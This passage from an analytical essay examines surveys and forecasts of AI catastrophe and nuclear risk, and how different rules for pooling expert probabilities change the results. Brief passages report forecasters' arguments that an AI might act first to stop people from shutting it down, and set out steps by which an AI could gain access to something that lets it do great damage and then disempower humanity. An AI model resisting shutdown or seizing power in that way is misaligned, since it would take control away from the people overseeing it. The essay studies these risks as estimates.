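These differences all appear in lists of estimates. Aird's database includes Ord's 10% and Fodor's 0.05%, and at least records what each estimate was about. Popular lists of "p(doom)", informal shorthand for a person's probability of AI catastrophe, put survey medians next to remarks from interviews and often omit both the outcome and the date. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will take control, and a 25% chance that everybody would then die, could be listed at 40% or 10%. A 10% risk over a century, if spread evenly, is about 1% per decade, so an entry without a date could be misread by a factor of ten.

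Even careful forecasters can describe their own numbers wrongly. In November 2025, LEAP's organisers reworded a published result that had presented a forecast of what the panellists would later think as the probability of an event. The two can differ. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to say in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid may still be nearly certain that it won't have been, because she expects those panellists to be wrong.

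### The defence of the researcher survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the 2023 survey's questions were framed from the point of view of people already worried about existential risk. If researchers who share his opinion ignore the invitation, the respondents will be more worried than the profession as a whole. About 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't take part.

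Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this kind of criticism for AI Impacts. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Half of the participants answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any reference to extinction. Of the people who began the survey, 95% finished it, so few could have quit when they reached the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.

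Response rates differed between groups. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as invitees in general, and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would have raised the figures.

A rough calculation supports Grace. From a tiny informal poll, she estimates that objections to the survey might account for a tenth of the people who didn't respond, though she thinks this unlikely. If so, of every 100 people invited, 15 took part and eight or nine of the other 85 were objectors. If all the objectors would have answered 0%, and everyone else would have answered as the respondents did, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers the survey received. According to Grace, the 45th percentile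 on the extinction questions is still 5%, so the bias would have to be a good deal larger to change the headline figure.

Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of such machines also gave a median of 5%, so worried enthusiasts can't be responsible for the figure. But the same result supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If people who have barely thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be the number educated people give when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible". The survey probably represents what AI researchers would say, but it is much less clear that their answers draw on their expertise.

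Grace concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across question wordings, and that she can't tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some participants wrote in other disasters, and calling the result a "risk of extinction" could mislead if many had those in mind. She thinks the figures should prompt more careful study and doesn't want anyone to act on the exact numbers.

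### Guesses that nobody writes down

Grace's other defence is that governments can't avoid guessing. A minister who decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is betting on the size of its benefits and harms. Grace argues that where no reliable model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. A minister faced with the panel split between 0.1% and 40% must also choose one policy, and in doing so she gives some weight to each camp, even if she never says how much.

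Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom because of a high estimate, so they leave aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk.

They also make a guess themselves when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected that if forecasts are as unreliable as they say, they can't be confident in this claim either, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. The objection seems right, because anyone who says a policy increases a risk is comparing two probabilities, even without putting numbers on them. Their point about legitimacy still holds, because a government that closes a laboratory owes the owners a better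 reason than a survey median.

Another reply to the critics is that words hide the same differences. Morgan, who is as wary of words as he is of pooling, describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on terms proposed for the agency's guidelines on cancer. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied between members by four orders of magnitude, and the highest that counted as "not likely" varied by more than five. Some probabilities counted as "likely" for one member and "not likely" for another.

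Numbers make such differences much easier to find. Nobody would have noticed that researchers rated loss of control as likelier than AI catastrophe in general if both groups had answered "a serious possibility". LEAP's organisers could correct their wording because the figure came from a specific question that anyone could look up. But readers need the individual answers and the exact wording to see these differences, because the median alone hides them about as much as a verbal answer would.

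### What better questions could fix

Researchers could remove several of the differences fairly easily by using the same definitions, deadlines and scenarios, and by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately. That would clear up most of the confusion between LEAP and the Delphi study, and some of the confusion at the summit. They can't do this for existing estimates, so old entries in a database will stay hard to compare.

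The choice between percentages and odds is harder to avoid, because every question needs some format. A survey can use both and publish both results, but someone then has to decide what to do with two medians that may be thousands of times apart. An interviewer could also show each expert her two answers and ask her to reconcile them.

Morgan gives an everyday example of how such probing can help. He asks a colleague for the longest that a drive to the airport could take in normal traffic, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, and the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss his flight. After two more questions, the colleague settles on 65 minutes, raising his upper limit by almost half without Morgan having told him anything. But the colleague had many past drives to draw on, and Morgan warns that some subjects have no experts who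 can predict, however much they know. This becomes more likely the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave. The outcome of advanced AI depends heavily on both.

Better recruitment can make a panel represent a profession, but researchers still have to choose which profession to ask. They can at least report the estimates of AI researchers, safety specialists and superforecasters separately, as the 2022 tournament did.

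Differences in how forecasters model the world are the hardest to deal with, because they persist when everything else matches. The participants in that tournament shared a definition of extinction and a deadline, and argued for months, yet the middle half of the AI experts' estimates still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If the organisers had recruited twice as many people from one side, the median could have moved a long way without anybody changing their mind.

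## How much the choice of pooling rule changes the answer

Researchers who have settled on a panel, a question and a deadline still need a formula for combining the answers. If five experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their pooled answer could be 1%, 5% or 17%, depending on the formula.

### Four formulas

In the table, *n* is the number of experts, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are their probabilities and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the corresponding odds.

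| Rule | Formula | Result for the five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* | 17.2% |
| Median | the middle answer | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *o* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), converted back with *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*) | 4.4% |
| Extremized pool | the same, with *o* raised to a power *d* greater than 1 | 1.0% if *d* = 1.5 |

The geometric mean of the experts' odds gives a probability of 4.4%. Their odds are roughly 0.001, 0.01, 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The product of these is about 0.0000002, and the fifth root of that is 0.046, or about 1 to 22. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result, so statisticians also call this rule the logarithmic pool. They call the mean of probabilities the linear pool.

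The formula matters much less when experts roughly agree. Four estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war, for example, run from 0.39% to 2.21%. Their mean is 1.1% and the geometric mean of their odds is 0.84%. If all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the two rules usually differ by no more than three percentage points. Estimates of AI risk are seldom that close together. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to the first question about extinction or disempowerment was more than three times the median.

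### One expert revises her answer

Suppose the most sceptical of the five experts lowers her answer from 0.1% to one in a million, or to zero. Or suppose the most worried expert raises their answer from 60% to 99.9%.

| Rule | Original panel | Lowest answer becomes one in a million | Lowest answer becomes zero | Highest answer becomes 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% | 25.2% |
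| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Extremized pool (*d* = 1.5) | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 6.4% |

The sceptic's change of mind barely moves the arithmetic mean, because 0.1% was already close to zero. But it divides her odds by a thousand, which lowers the geometric mean of the five odds by a factor of about four, the fifth root of a thousand. If she had answered zero, the pooled odds would be zero whatever the other four answers were.

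*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, treats this sensitivity as a reason to prefer the mean. One member of a five-person panel can move the mean by at most 20 percentage points, which limits the damage from an unreliable source. The same member could pull a geometric mean of odds arbitrarily close to zero. But the mean can still depend heavily on one high estimate. In the example, one person contributes 60 of the 86 percentage points that are added up to calculate it.

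### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose that after the survey closes, all five experts read about a new finding and agree that it is five times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Each of them should then multiply her odds of extinction from AI by five. An analyst could either pool the old answers and apply the update to the pooled figure, or pool the updated answers.

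| Order | Mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 51% | 21% | 19% |
| Update, then pool | 34% | 21% | 19% |

A rule has *external Bayesianity* if pooling the experts' judgments before updating on new evidence gives the same result as pooling them afterward. The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it has this property, so a group that uses it revises its opinion as a single rational person would. The median also gives the same result in either order in this example, because multiplying everyone's odds by five leaves the same expert in the middle.

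*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024), a philosophical survey of these rules, explains the mean's failure with a theorem Madansky proved in 1964. A weighted mean of probabilities is guaranteed to pass the test only if one person gets all the weight. Otherwise, it passes only when the experts agree either on how likely the evidence was or on what to conclude from it.

But Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang know equally much about horse racing and get equal weight in a forecast of today's race. Daniel thinks that a horse called Sugar very probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very probably lost. They then learn that she won. Daniel made the better prediction, so it seems reasonable to give his opinion about today's race more weight, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

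The mean of probabilities makes this adjustment automatically if the analyst pools first. Raiffa showed that updating the pooled figure is the same as multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the evidence, then rescaling the weights to sum to 100%. If Daniel had given Sugar's win 90% and Fang had given it 10%, equal weights would become 90% and 10%. In the AI example, the most worried expert gave the alarming finding a higher probability than anyone else did, so her weight doubles from 20% to about 40%, which is why pooling first gives 51%. Whether this reweighting is a flaw depends on whether having expected the finding is a sign of better judgment.

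### Splitting a catastrophe into parts

The mean of probabilities has its own theoretical advantage when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One divides this into 9% for extinction and 1% for permanent disempowerment, and the other does the reverse.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Neither | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
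| First expert | 9% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Second expert | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| Mean of probabilities | 5% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% | 6.3% |

With three outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of each outcome's probabilities, here 3%, 3% and 90%. These add up to 96%, so the analyst scales them up to total 100%. The pooled chance of catastrophe is then about 6.3%, although both experts said 10%. If the survey had asked only whether there would be a catastrophe, the same rule would have given 10%.

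The mean avoids this because it has a property called *marginalization*, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave to that event. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that any rule with this property must be a weighted mean of the experts' probabilities if it also keeps every probability on which they all agree. Combined with Madansky's result, this means that no rule that outputs one probability can have both of these properties and external Bayesianity unless it copies one expert.

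*Average probabilities, not log odds* describes an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Pooling the odds separately for each event gives 32.5% for each, so the three probabilities add up to 97.5%. A commenter suggested rescaling them to 100%. The author replied that the pooled probability of the first event would then rise merely because someone had also asked about the other two.

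This objection matters little when respondents answer one yes-or-no question about each hazard. It matters more when they divide probability among several outcomes, as in the 2023 survey, where researchers divided 100 points among five long-run outcomes. The logarithmic pool of those answers would depend on how many outcomes the organisers listed.

Elkin and Pettigrew add an argument based on accuracy. If a group's pooled probabilities are not a weighted mean of its members' probabilities, there is another set of probabilities that every member expects to be more accurate. In the two-expert example, both experts would rather report 10% than 6.3%. For a single yes-or-no question, however, any figure between the lowest and highest answers is a weighted mean under some set of weights, so the five experts could not all object to 4.4%, or to 17.2%.

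### What a very low answer reveals

An expert who gives an extreme probability may have strong evidence for it. Neyman and Roughgarden (2023) argue in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that the logarithmic pool particularly suits calibrated experts, whose 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose one calibrated expert gives an event 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The first must have strong evidence against the event, while the second has no evidence either way. The logarithmic pool is about 3% and the linear pool is about 25%. The lower figure seems better, since the expert at 50% has given no reason to doubt the other.

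A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* also found that averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities in a computer simulation. A probability started at 50% and moved towards 0 or 1 as news came in, and each simulated expert reported its value at a random moment. Experts who looked later knew more and tended to give more extreme answers. Averaging log odds did better because it gave those answers more influence.

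Both examples treat 50% as the opinion of someone who knows nothing, which is a strange starting point for human extinction. The essay itself describes two experts who predict the next 20 tosses of a coin. The first gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, and the second gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert claims special knowledge, even though one in a million is the more extreme figure. Similarly, an AI researcher who says 0.1% may have refuted the case for worry in detail or may never have looked at it.

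Two examples from the same discussion show why the same set of estimates can call for different answers. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which is obviously wrong and would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. In the second, ten people estimate their chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the Covid virus contains it, and says one in ten. Here everyone should listen to the tenth person. A formula that uses only the ten numbers will give the same result in both cases. The dispute over AI is similar, because people disagree about whether the worried minority is reasoning badly or has looked at evidence that the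 others haven't.

### Shared and separate evidence

The right rule also depends on how much evidence the experts share. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who begin with the same opinions about a coin's bias. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. If they pool their opinions about the bias logarithmically, they get the opinion they would have held after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, which gives their combined evidence only half the weight it should have.

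Averaging the two sets of opinions linearly is worse, because it produces a distribution with a peak near each person's result and a dip in the middle, where the truth probably lies. Linear averaging does quite well, though, if the two people report only their probability that the next toss will land heads. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that, for a broad family of starting opinions and equal numbers of tosses, averaging those predictions gives exactly the same probability as logarithmically pooling the opinions about the coin's bias.

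Extremizing can restore the lost strength. If the experts all had the same evidence, the exponent *d* should be 1, which leaves the pooled estimate unchanged. If they all started at 50% and their evidence was entirely separate, *d* should equal the number of experts, which cancels the root in the formula. For the five AI experts, setting *d* to 5 would give about one in five million.

That figure depends heavily on the probability the experts started from. If they had all started at 1% instead, the same five answers would justify a pooled probability of 95%. Neither figure is a credible estimate of AI risk, because real experts share most of their evidence. But any analyst who extremizes has to assume a starting point. With the milder exponent of 1.5, extremizing away from 50% lowers the pooled probability from 4.4% to 1.0%, while extremizing away from 1% raises it to 8.9%.

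Sometimes the analyst needs to know more than the starting probability. Suppose a dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one each to Anna, Ben and Carl, and the highest card wins. Anna and Ben each look at their own card and say that Carl has a 50% chance of winning. Anyone with the king would have said 0%, so neither of them has it, and Carl is certain to win. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 50%. Treating the two answers as independent evidence, from a starting probability of one in three, gives only 67%. To reach 100%, the analyst has to know how the game works.

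### Pooling for a decision

According to a reader's comment under *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay that relies on the geometric mean of odds, Toby Ord was prominent among those who objected to using that rule for every purpose. One objection concerns decisions. Suppose someone can choose between a sure prize worth 10 and a gamble on a prize worth 500, and two experts put the chance of winning at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and looks better than the sure prize. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, so the gamble is worth about 5 and looks worse.

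Suppose the second expert instead says one in a billion. The mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls so far that the gamble would look worse than the sure 10 even if the prize were 500,000. This seems wrong, because there may be an even chance that the first expert is right, and then the gamble is worth 50,000. Defenders of the geometric mean reply that no calibrated forecaster would say one in a billion without overwhelming evidence. That is true of good forecasters, but scientists sometimes calculate a tiny probability from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

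The mean isn't always right for decisions either. Suppose two experts put the annual chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and what matters is how long it will last. The mean of 5.05% implies an expected life of about 20 years. But the first expert expects 10 years and the second expects 1,000, which average 505 years. Applying 5.05% to every year is misleading because each year the institution survives makes the second expert more likely to be right. Anyone who turns a pooled annual risk of AI catastrophe into a risk for the century faces the same problem.

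It is safer to calculate the consequences under each expert's probability and then average the consequences. For a simple gamble, this gives the same answer as the mean of probabilities. It doesn't settle how much weight each expert deserves, which depends partly on whether the experts are offering rival models or their considered overall judgments. If one forecast assumes that language models will lead to superintelligence and another assumes that they won't, an analyst should average the probabilities, weighted by how likely each assumption is. The geometric mean of odds is better suited to forecasters who have already taken one another's arguments into account.

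Supporters of the geometric mean of odds as a default now accept this exception and a few others. They suggest the median when a panel includes badly calibrated people who can't be removed, and extremizing when a group's past forecasts have been too timid. These exceptions are sensible, but an analyst can't easily tell which one applies to AI catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the experts' forecasts of extinction are too timid or too bold, and one side trusts the people whom the other would remove as badly calibrated.

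The choice of rule can also depend on how someone plans to score the forecast. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. It equals the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this score, the mean of a group's probabilities always does better than the group's members do on average, unless they all agree. For the five AI experts, the mean's penalty is 0.05 lower than their average penalty, whether or not extinction occurs. The geometric mean of odds has no such guarantee. If extinction doesn't occur, its penalty is only 0.002, compared with 0.03 for the mean. If extinction does occur, its penalty is 0.91, which is worse than the experts' average of 0.74.

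Under the logarithmic score, the logarithmic pool has the advantage instead. Neyman and Roughgarden explain that each standard scoring rule has a matching pooling rule, which guarantees the largest possible improvement over trusting a randomly chosen expert. The logarithmic pool is the match for this score. Someone who wants the most accurate figure therefore has to decide first which errors to penalize most, and the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more severely.

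### A test on resolved questions

When theory doesn't settle which rule to use, forecasters can check which would have worked best in the past. Neyman and Roughgarden cite two studies, by Satopää and colleagues in 2014 and by Sevilla in 2021, as evidence that the logarithmic pool does very well on real data. Satopää and colleagues analyzed answers from about 1,300 people to 69 questions about world politics. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median, and extremizing it improved the Brier score further.

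Resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus provide a larger test. These are the Brier scores (lower is better) for 847 yes-or-no questions. In the second column, people who had updated their forecasts recently get more weight.

| Rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |

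The rules rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them are small. Switching from the worst rule to the best improved the unweighted score by 0.008. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule by at least 0.013, so the weighted median beat the unweighted geometric mean of odds.

Extremizing had mixed results. An exponent of 2.5 made the unweighted geometric mean slightly worse on the Brier score and clearly worse on the logarithmic score. In a later sample of 899 questions, a version that moved forecasts away from the site's historical average did best. About 36% of the questions had resolved "yes", and moving forecasts away from 36% improved the recency-weighted Brier score from 0.116 to 0.106. That calculation had the benefit of hindsight because the 36% came from the same questions, and there is no such average for AI catastrophe.

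These results are a reasonable guide to elections and product launches, but a poor guide to tiny probabilities. The Metaculus data ran only from 1% to 99%, so no forecaster could answer one in a thousand or one in a million. Even if they could have, the Brier score would barely have changed, because when an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% is penalized only about 0.0001 more than a forecast of 0.1%. A test of this kind can't show which rule is best for tiny probabilities, where the rules' results differ most.

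### A survey answer that fell from 19% to 1.6%

Bates entered the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone built artificial general intelligence. Bates divided the route to catastrophe into six steps, adapted from an earlier report by Joseph Carlsmith, and asked 42 people in online communities that discuss AI risk for the probability of each step given the ones before it.

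| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% |
| The AI gains access to something that lets it do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
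| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| **All six steps (the product)** | **18.7%** |

When Bates asked directly for the overall risk, the average answer was 23.2%, not far from the product. But the essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds of 5,000 simulated results. For each result, Bates had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiply the answers. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%.

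Nearly all of the fall from 18.7% to the headline figure of 1.6% comes from summarising the 5,000 simulated results with the geometric mean of odds. When a computer picks the answers to each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the mean of the results should be close to the 18.7% that Bates started with. Bates argues, correctly, that averages hide how easily a chain of steps can break, and this explains why so many of the simulated results were low. If four steps have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, for example, the product is 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% can't raise it.

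In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, a reader who worked at the FTX Foundation asked what could justify forming odds in this way. The discussion included an example that shows the difficulty, in which someone flips a fair coin to choose which of two other coins to flip. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%, so the chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%, which can't be right, because the same calculation gives 9.9% for tails.

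The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used, gives the correct 50% only because the two coins' biases are symmetric around 50%. If the coins landed heads 10% and 0.1% of the time, the true chance of heads would be 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds would give about 1%. Bates describes the simulated results as possible worlds, some safe and some dangerous, so they are like a choice among many such coins. Someone who doesn't know which world is real should bet according to the arithmetic mean.

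In reply, Bates accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple mean but said that the distribution mattered more than any single summary of it. However, the distribution shows how much 42 respondents disagreed, and the share of simulated results below 3% is not the probability that the real risk is below 3%. Bates also acknowledges that the method fails if answers to different steps are correlated. They probably are, because people who doubt one step tend to doubt others, and picking each answer separately loses that connection. The geometric mean of odds would have been more convincing as a way to pool the 42 people's own overall estimates, which are considered judgments of a single question.

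### The tournament forecasts under three rules

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how the choice of pooling rule affects a comparison between hazards. The figures below are based on each participant's forecast for 2100, converted to a constant annual risk, with superforecasters and experts pooled together and answers of exactly zero left out.

| Rule | Extinction from AI, per year | Extinction from nuclear war, per year | AI ÷ nuclear war |
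|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 5.8 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 10 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.00094% | 5.8 |

The highest pooled figure for AI is 22 times the lowest. If the annual rates held until 2100, the total risk from AI would be about 9% under the mean, 1% under the median and 0.4% under the geometric mean of odds. A government might well treat a 9% risk differently from a 0.4% one. But AI comes out about six to ten times as dangerous as nuclear war under every rule.

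One reason is that the participants most worried about AI tended to be more worried about nuclear war too, so a rule that gives their answers more weight raises both figures. When probabilities are small, the geometric mean of odds has the further advantage of removing almost all the effect of general pessimism on the comparison, because the ratio between two pooled risks is almost exactly the geometric mean of the ratios in individual participants' answers.

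Pooling rules can rank the same risks differently, though. Suppose three experts all put nuclear war at 1%, while two put AI at 0.1% and the third puts it at 30%. AI then ranks first under the mean (about 10%), but second under the median (0.1%) and the geometric mean of odds (0.75%). A small group that fears only AI could produce the same pattern in a real survey. The agreement between the rules in the tournament depended on the particular forecasts, and it was stronger for the order of the risks than for the gaps between them. AI was about 14 times as dangerous as natural causes other than disease under the mean, but about 200 times under the median.

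The result also depends on how zeros are handled. Seven participants gave exactly zero for AI and ten gave zero for nuclear war. With those answers included, the geometric mean of odds would be zero for both hazards, so they could not be ranked. Replacing each zero with an annual risk of one in a trillion would roughly halve the pooled figure for AI and cut the figure for nuclear war by more than half, making the pooled risk from AI about seven times that from nuclear war. That ratio is well within the range in the table, but it relies on a replacement value that the analyst chose and no participant gave.

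The comparison has no row for engineered pathogens, because the organisers kept those questions out of the main tournament to avoid spreading dangerous information.

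## Whether AI's place in the ranking holds when the panel, date or threshold changes

In the 2022 tournament, AI ranked above nuclear war under every pooling rule, but that comparison covered only extinction by 2100. The organisers also asked about 2030 and 2050, and about global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. In the table, the AI forecasts come from a write-up by Hadshar and the organisers, and the nuclear forecasts come from a companion post by the Forecasting Research Institute. All figures are medians, and the larger of each pair is in bold.

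| Outcome | AI (superforecasters) | Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | AI (AI experts) | Nuclear weapons (nuclear experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | **0.5%** | 0.35% | **1%** |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | **1.83%** | **5%** | 3.4% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | **4%** | **12%** | 8% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | **0.001%** | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | **0.03%** | 0.01% | **1.1%** | 0.12% |
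| Extinction by 2100 | **0.38%** | 0.074% | **3%** | 0.55% |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first in four of the six rows. The specialists ranked AI first in four rows and nuclear weapons first in one, with a tie in the other. So either "AI is the greatest danger" or "nuclear war is the greatest danger" can be a fair summary of the tournament, depending on the row and the panel.

### Dates and thresholds

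Both groups expected most of the danger from AI to come later in the century. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but only a fifth as likely by 2100. A defence ministry planning for this decade and a foundation planning for the century could therefore use the same forecasts and put different hazards first.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts for 2030 on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP expert panel, the median expert gave AI a 0.08% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and a 1% chance if it is rapid. In 2022, the nuclear experts gave nuclear catastrophe the same 1% chance, so rapid progress may have closed the short-term gap between the two risks. But these figures come from different panels and years,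 and nobody has since asked one group both questions.

The threshold matters because these forecasters, like the 2008 respondents, thought an AI catastrophe would be more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. The superforecasters' probability of extinction by 2100 was about 18% of their probability of catastrophe for AI, and about 2% for nuclear weapons. Forecasters argued that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare people in the Arctic or on remote Pacific islands. Killing even a tenth of humanity would take a great many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some argued that AI would also leave survivors, because it would have little reason to spend resources hunting down remote communities. Others replied that an AI might use up resources that people need to survive, or act first to stop people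 from shutting it down.

Nuclear winter also seems to explain much of the disagreement between the panels. Nuclear experts thought a catastrophe was twice as likely as superforecasters did, but they thought extinction was seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about what a nuclear war would do to the climate than about whether one would happen.

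Comparing thresholds across studies is riskier than comparing them within one. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Yet the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a nuclear catastrophe that kills some 800 million people a 1.83% chance by 2050, or about 1.5% by 2045 when interpolated. The larger disaster can't be more probable, because any event that kills 800 million also kills 10 million. If the 2024 superforecasters are right, its chance by 2045 is below 1%. That is close to the 0.73% that the 2022 superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2050, so nuclear weapons' lead over AI in that comparison might disappear.

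### Panels

A third group in the tournament, specialists in existential risk generally, gave median estimates of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 0.7% for extinction from nuclear weapons. By these estimates, AI is about seven times as likely to cause extinction, close to the factor of five in each of the other two panels. All three panels rank AI above nuclear weapons for extinction by 2100, although they disagree greatly about the size of the risks.

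Members of the public did not share that view. In a parallel survey, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% from nuclear weapons and 2% from AI, and the chance by 2030 at 1% from nuclear weapons and 0.001% from AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that set no deadline for extinction, 70% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would end the human race. For AI the figure was 44%, which placed it seventh of nine hazards, behind asteroids. In another survey that year, 42% of respondents picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and 4% picked AI. Few people would prefer the public's forecasts to the specialists', but an official who says that AI ranks above nuclear war should specify whose ranking that is.

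An online reanalysis of the tournament's raw data would, if correct, remove AI's lead among specialists. It puts the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction by 2100 at 3%, the same figure that AI experts gave for AI. The organisers' table gives 0.55%, from 13 nuclear experts. The reanalysis figures are also higher than the organisers' for 2050 (1.2% against 0.12%) and 2030 (0.075% against 0.02%).

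The organisers' figure is more credible. The reanalyst extracted the 3% by hand and notes that the nuclear experts' answers closely resemble the AI experts' answers about AI, as you would expect if columns had been mixed up. The same article gives 0.01% as the superforecasters' probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, but that is their figure for extinction. Still, a median of 13 answers is the seventh-highest answer, and a few different recruits could have changed it substantially.

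Another way to change the panel is to keep only the people who were best at predicting one another's answers. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. That is barely above the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave nuclear weapons, but the top fifth's own nuclear figure was probably lower, because good predictors tended to give lower estimates for other risks too.

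Even within a single panel, the order depends on which part of the range of answers one compares. In the annual risks from the previous section, AI's median is about ten times that of nuclear weapons. But *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that at the 5th percentile, among the most optimistic non-zero answers, the risk from nuclear weapons is about seven times that from AI. The order reverses because estimates for AI are more spread out, extending both lower and higher than those for nuclear weapons.

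### The speed of AI progress

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. Hadshar describes the first change as superforecasters more than quadrupling their forecasts of AI risk.

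That reading looks doubtful because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction given AGI without naming a cause. Before anyone mentioned AGI, the median superforecaster had already put extinction from any cause at 1%, and the median expert had put it at 6%. The apparent jump could come largely from switching from one cause to all causes, so these answers can't show how far AGI's arrival would move AI up the ranking.

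LEAP provides better evidence because its experts estimated the risk from AI and from all causes under the same scenarios. If progress is rapid, their median estimates are a 10% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. When the researchers divided each expert's estimate for AI by that expert's total, AI's median share of the risk was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

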